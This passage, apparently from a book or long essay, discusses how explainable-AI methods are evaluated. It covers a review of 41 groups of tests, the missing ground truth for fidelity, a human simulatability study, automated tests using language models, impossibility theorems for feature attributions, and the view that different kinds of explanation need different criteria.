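The review by Dembinsky and colleagues, which keeps the Handbook's terms, shows how many measures the field already has. Their 41 groups of tests come from 362 of the 1,459 papers they examined, and each group addresses at least one of seven desirable properties:

- Parsimony: the output is concise.
- Plausibility: the output matches human expectations.
- Coverage: the method produces an output for every case.
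- Fidelity: the output reflects the model's true reasoning.
- Continuity: similar cases get similar outputs.
- Consistency: repeated runs give stable outputs.
- Efficiency: the method is quick and widely usable.

The review also distinguishes five types of explanation: feature attributions, concepts, examples (including counterfactuals and prototypes), readable surrogate models, and generated text. Of the 41 groups, 19 fit only one type, 7 fit two to four, and 15 fit all five. Some measures therefore apply to very different methods.

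These figures are generous because they include uses that Dembinsky and colleagues consider possible but did not find in the literature. There are 110 pairings of a group with a type it fits, and the literature directly supports only 59 of them. If every group has at least one supported use, at most 18 groups can have support for more than one type. Two groups have support for generated text, compared with 25 for feature attributions.

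Measures that fit every type include an explanation's size and running time, but these reveal little about whether the explanation is true. Dembinsky and colleagues consider fidelity the most critical property for trust. Eighteen groups address it directly and three more in part, but the most popular ones are specialised. For an attribution, researchers typically change the features it ranks highly and see whether the prediction changes. For a counterfactual, they check whether the altered input gets the desired prediction, and for a surrogate, how often it agrees with the model. Both of the latter figures come under "fidelity", but a counterfactual method that succeeds in 95 per cent of cases is not therefore more faithful than a surrogate that agrees with the model in 90 per cent.

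A few fidelity tests could apply to all five types. One is to replace the model's weights with random ones and check that the explanation changes. This can expose a bad method, but it does not rank the methods that pass.

Few measures have a threshold for a good explanation, and researchers have no agreed way to combine them. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for fidelity and 0.4 for parsimony, while method B scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, at 0.70 to A's 0.65. If fidelity counts for 70 per cent of the total, A scores higher, at 0.75 to B's 0.66. Someone comparing the methods can avoid choosing weights only if one method does at least as well as the other on every measure.

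Some methods also build a measure into their procedure. A counterfactual search, for example, looks for an input close to the original, so a good closeness score mainly shows that the search worked. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a measure may stop being a reliable test once methods optimise for it.

The review is a fairly good test of the Handbook's argument. A shared vocabulary helped to sort hundreds of tests, but the review still found no consensus on when to use which one. It did not run the tests, so it can't show how often two measures would rank the same methods differently.

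### An odd heatmap

Fidelity is difficult to measure because there is usually no ground truth about the model's actual reasons to check an explanation against. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with heatmaps that look right or wrong to a person. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cat on a sofa as "cat".

| | The method works | The method fails |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the cat | The heatmap is bright on the cat | The heatmap may be bright on the sofa |
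| The network uses the sofa | The heatmap is bright on the sofa | The heatmap may be bright on the cat |

An explanation that highlights the cat is no more conclusive than one that highlights the sofa, because a faulty method can hide a faulty network. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that people who judge an explanation by its appearance are right in only one of the four cases, when both the network and the method work.

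The most common group of tests, with 119 references, compares explanations with a supposedly known answer, often a region that people have marked as important. If a network uses the sofa to recognize a cat, but people have marked the cat, an accurate heatmap will score badly. A heatmap that always highlights the middle of the picture may score well, because photographers tend to put the cat there.

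Researchers can test a method on a model they have built so that the correct explanation is known in advance, as in the TCAV experiment with captioned pictures. But a method that succeeds on networks made for the test may not work on the network a hospital or a bank uses.

Freiesleben and König think many researchers who build XAI benchmarks ignore the lack of ground truth. These researchers define a property with little justification, optimise their own method for it, and then score other methods by the same standard, often including methods designed for something else. In their view, this turns the benchmark into "advertisement space". They think it would be better either to give up benchmarks and evaluate explanations qualitatively, or to define success by what the explanation is for.

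### Predicting what a model will do

One purpose of an explanation might be to help people predict the model's outputs. These predictions have a ground truth even if nobody knows why the model produces those outputs, because researchers can run the model and check whether the predictions were right.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five methods in this way. Besides LIME, they used Anchor, which gives a rule under which the prediction very probably stays the same; a "decision boundary" method, which shows step by step how to reverse the prediction; a prototype method; and a composite of all four. The models predicted whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students gave 2,166 answers across 39 tests.

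In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted its output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Students therefore couldn't succeed just by answering the underlying question correctly.

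The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
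| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

This is a common measure because it scores weights, rules, altered inputs and prototypes in the same unit, but the ranking depends on the data. The composite ranks first for film reviews and last for personal records, while LIME ranks fourth for the reviews and first for the records.

Most of the differences could also be due to chance, and Hase and Bansal themselves advise caution. Only LIME's gain on personal records and the prototype method's gain in the counterfactual test were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. On personal records, LIME's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 2 to 20 points and Anchor's from about −4 to 14, so the study can't establish that LIME was better than Anchor even there. The table contains 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about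 one significant result in that many. The comparisons are also not independent, because each answer is counted twice, once by data and once by test.

Their examples show why an accurate explanation may not help people predict what a model will do. In one, the model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive. The rating became negative when "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were changed. Anchor's explanation of the original rating was the single word "bittersweet", a condition for a positive rating that doesn't help predict the new rating once the word is gone. Only 7 of 13 students predicted the change after seeing explanations from the various methods.

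Students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted success. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This doesn't rule out a weak relationship, but it is a reason not to rank methods by asking people which explanations they like.

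Hase and Bansal published their study a year before the Handbook and deliberately did not distinguish interpretability from explainability. They could still score five very different methods because they had defined the task precisely. The Handbook's premise that common measures need a common vocabulary is therefore true only in a weak sense. Researchers have to agree on what counts as a correct prediction, but not on what counts as an explanation.

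### Language models as test subjects

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models to make the predictions instead. *ALMANACS* (2023) is a benchmark in which one language model predicts another's answers to yes-or-no questions. Its test questions differ systematically from those that come with explanations, so the predictor cannot do well just by interpolating between answers it has seen. In 2025, Limpijankit and colleagues extended counterfactual tests to text-generation tasks. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), they found that explanations helped more with tasks that require skill than with those that require knowledge.

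Language models can bypass the explanations in the automated tests, a weakness named in the title of the 2026 paper. A capable predictor may know enough about the topic to guess the other model's answer without the explanation. *ALMANACS* raises a related problem. If a model usually answers correctly, an argument for the correct answer will help to predict its response, even if the argument's author knows nothing about the model's internals. In the experiments by Mayne and colleagues, explanations taken from other models provided most of the benefit. A method could therefore rank first in such a test without describing how the model works.

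This matters less if the purpose is prediction. A hospital that wants to know when its model will fail can use any text that helps it anticipate the failures, but a researcher who wants to know the mechanism needs a different test.

MIB and AxBench, two benchmarks from 2025, score different internal methods on the same task. Methods can then be compared by score even if their descriptions have little in common. For example, the company that wants to find angry emails could count how many a probe and a sparse autoencoder each find.

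### An impossibility result for attributions

Defining a task clearly can also show that a popular method is unsuited to it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who wants to know how a model responds to a small change in one feature, such as whether a higher income would raise a credit score. Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties.

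- *Complete* methods give attributions that add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, which is one or more reference inputs.
- *Linear* methods treat features separately if the model does. When a model just adds up one function per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Two banks that look only at income show why this can be a problem:

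Bank A: score = income / 2
Bank B: score = income up to an income of 3, and 6 − income above that

An applicant with an income of 4 has a score of 2 at both banks. If the baseline is an income of 0, where both scores are 0, every complete method must give income an attribution of +2. But an extra half unit of income would raise the score to 2.25 at Bank A and lower it to 1.5 at Bank B. The applicant can't tell from the attribution whether extra income would raise or lower the score.

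The theorem generalises the example. Take any input, any feature, and an interval around that feature's value. Let *g*₀ and *g*₁ be two ways in which the output could depend on the feature inside the interval, such as rising and falling. Someone sees only the attributions for this input and has to decide between *g*₀ and *g*₁, possibly with the help of a coin. The specificity is the lowest probability of deciding correctly for any model in the class that follows *g*₀, and the sensitivity is the same for *g*₁. For every complete and linear method, and every way of using its attributions,

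specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attributions and flips a coin gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The attributions therefore cannot guarantee a better result than guessing.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to take values beyond both ends of the interval, and the baseline must include some of these values. Second, the class of possible models must contain every model that follows *g*₀ or *g*₁ inside the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can meet the second condition.

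The result has limits. The attribution of +2 correctly describes how the score differs from the baseline, and the theorem does not apply to someone who has other information about the model. If the model is known to be linear, the attributions do identify its behaviour. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so SHAP might still do well on the networks that people actually train. The gradient, which is not a complete method, is reliable for sufficiently small changes. In the example, it is 0.5 at Bank A and −1 at Bank B.

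Bilodeau and colleagues also tested five attribution methods experimentally, training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether each method could be used to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all five did about as well as guessing.

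This supports ranking some of the simpler methods above SHAP for these two questions on simple tables. Yet participants in the disagreement study mostly preferred a version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, because querying the model repeatedly may then work better than any attribution. For instance, the applicant could ask the bank to run the model with an income of 4.5.

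Related results make different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and that scores for groups of features can avoid the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is about conflicting standards. It proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. ("Complete" does not refer to adding up here.)

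Suppose a lender in the divided town retrains its model, and the new version uses minority status where the old one used the district, but makes the same decisions for everyone. A ranking of the two features that is faithful to both versions has to change, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same and puts one feature first must be wrong about one version. Calling the features tied would avoid both problems but leave their order undecided. If a benchmark rewards faithfulness, stability and a definite order, its designers have to decide which one a good method may lack.

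### Different kinds of explanation

Some philosophers would not expect a single ranking. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four kinds of explanation, each with its own criteria.

| Kind | Purpose | What makes it good | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Find what in the model produced a particular output | It identifies factors that change the output | Saliency maps, LIME, Shapley values |
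| Explication | Make an output understandable to someone | The person understands it | Interface design, "what if" tools |
| Expectation | Show what the model does in general | The pattern holds reliably | Interpretable models, tests of robustness |
| Role | Justify using the model in its social setting | The use meets society's expectations | Human review, regulation |

Yao calls most existing taxonomies descriptive and proposes an evaluative one instead, which groups methods by how people should judge them. An accurate description can still leave out the criterion for judging a method. Including it makes clear that some comparisons are pointless, such as whether a heatmap is better than a rule that a doctor must review every diagnosis.

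Yao compares this to a patient who received the wrong prescription. Knowing that the prescriber was a doctor is enough to answer whether they were entitled to write it. But it doesn't explain the mistake, which could have come from poor judgement or a faulty instrument. Neither answer can replace the other, and neither is better in general.

The four kinds can still depend on one another. Yao thinks that an explanation people find clear should also match the mechanism that produced the output, and whether it does is a diagnostic question. A clear but false account would do well if it were judged only as an explication.

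Yao's categories are more useful for ruling out comparisons between methods than for making them. Saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values are all diagnostic, although they measure different things. Yao leaves developing measures for each category to future work.

### When purposes conflict

Even a single type of explanation can have conflicting purposes. Freiesleben and König give the example of counterfactuals, which can tell people how to get a better decision (recourse) or give them grounds to contest the one they received. Age should not appear in a counterfactual for recourse, because nobody can become younger, but it can appear in one for contesting a decision, because age discrimination may be a good reason to object.

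Suppose a bank's model refuses a 61-year-old applicant but would have approved the same person with a higher income or at the age of 59. The income counterfactual is more useful if the applicant still wants the loan, and the age counterfactual is more useful if the applicant wants to complain about age discrimination. One of the 41 groups of tests in the review measures actionability, or whether people can act on a counterfactual. A method with a perfect score on this measure would never mention age, so it would leave out the information the applicant needs for the complaint.

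The bank could not fix this by averaging the scores for recourse and contesting. A method with a middling average might include age in half of its counterfactuals, which would be a nuisance to the applicant seeking recourse and unreliable evidence for the applicant contesting the decision.

Freiesleben and König nevertheless defend benchmarks for methods that serve the same purpose. If two methods estimate the same quantity, researchers can rank them by accuracy and computing time. For example, income's Shapley value under the lending rule is 2/3. If one program estimates it as 0.65 and another as 0.60 in the same time, the first did better on this case. Freiesleben and König also propose studying whether debugging methods help developers debug their models, and testing whether the options suggested by recourse methods suit the people who receive them.

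This reply is convincing, and it is compatible with pluralism because two methods can be impossible to rank overall and still have a clear order in one respect. But "the same purpose" has to be specific. Hase and Bansal kept the purpose fixed, and the order of their five methods still changed between film reviews and personal records. A bank could rank two recourse methods by the share of refused applicants who manage to follow the advice and then get the loan, but it would have to repeat the test before relying on the result for a different model or group of customers.
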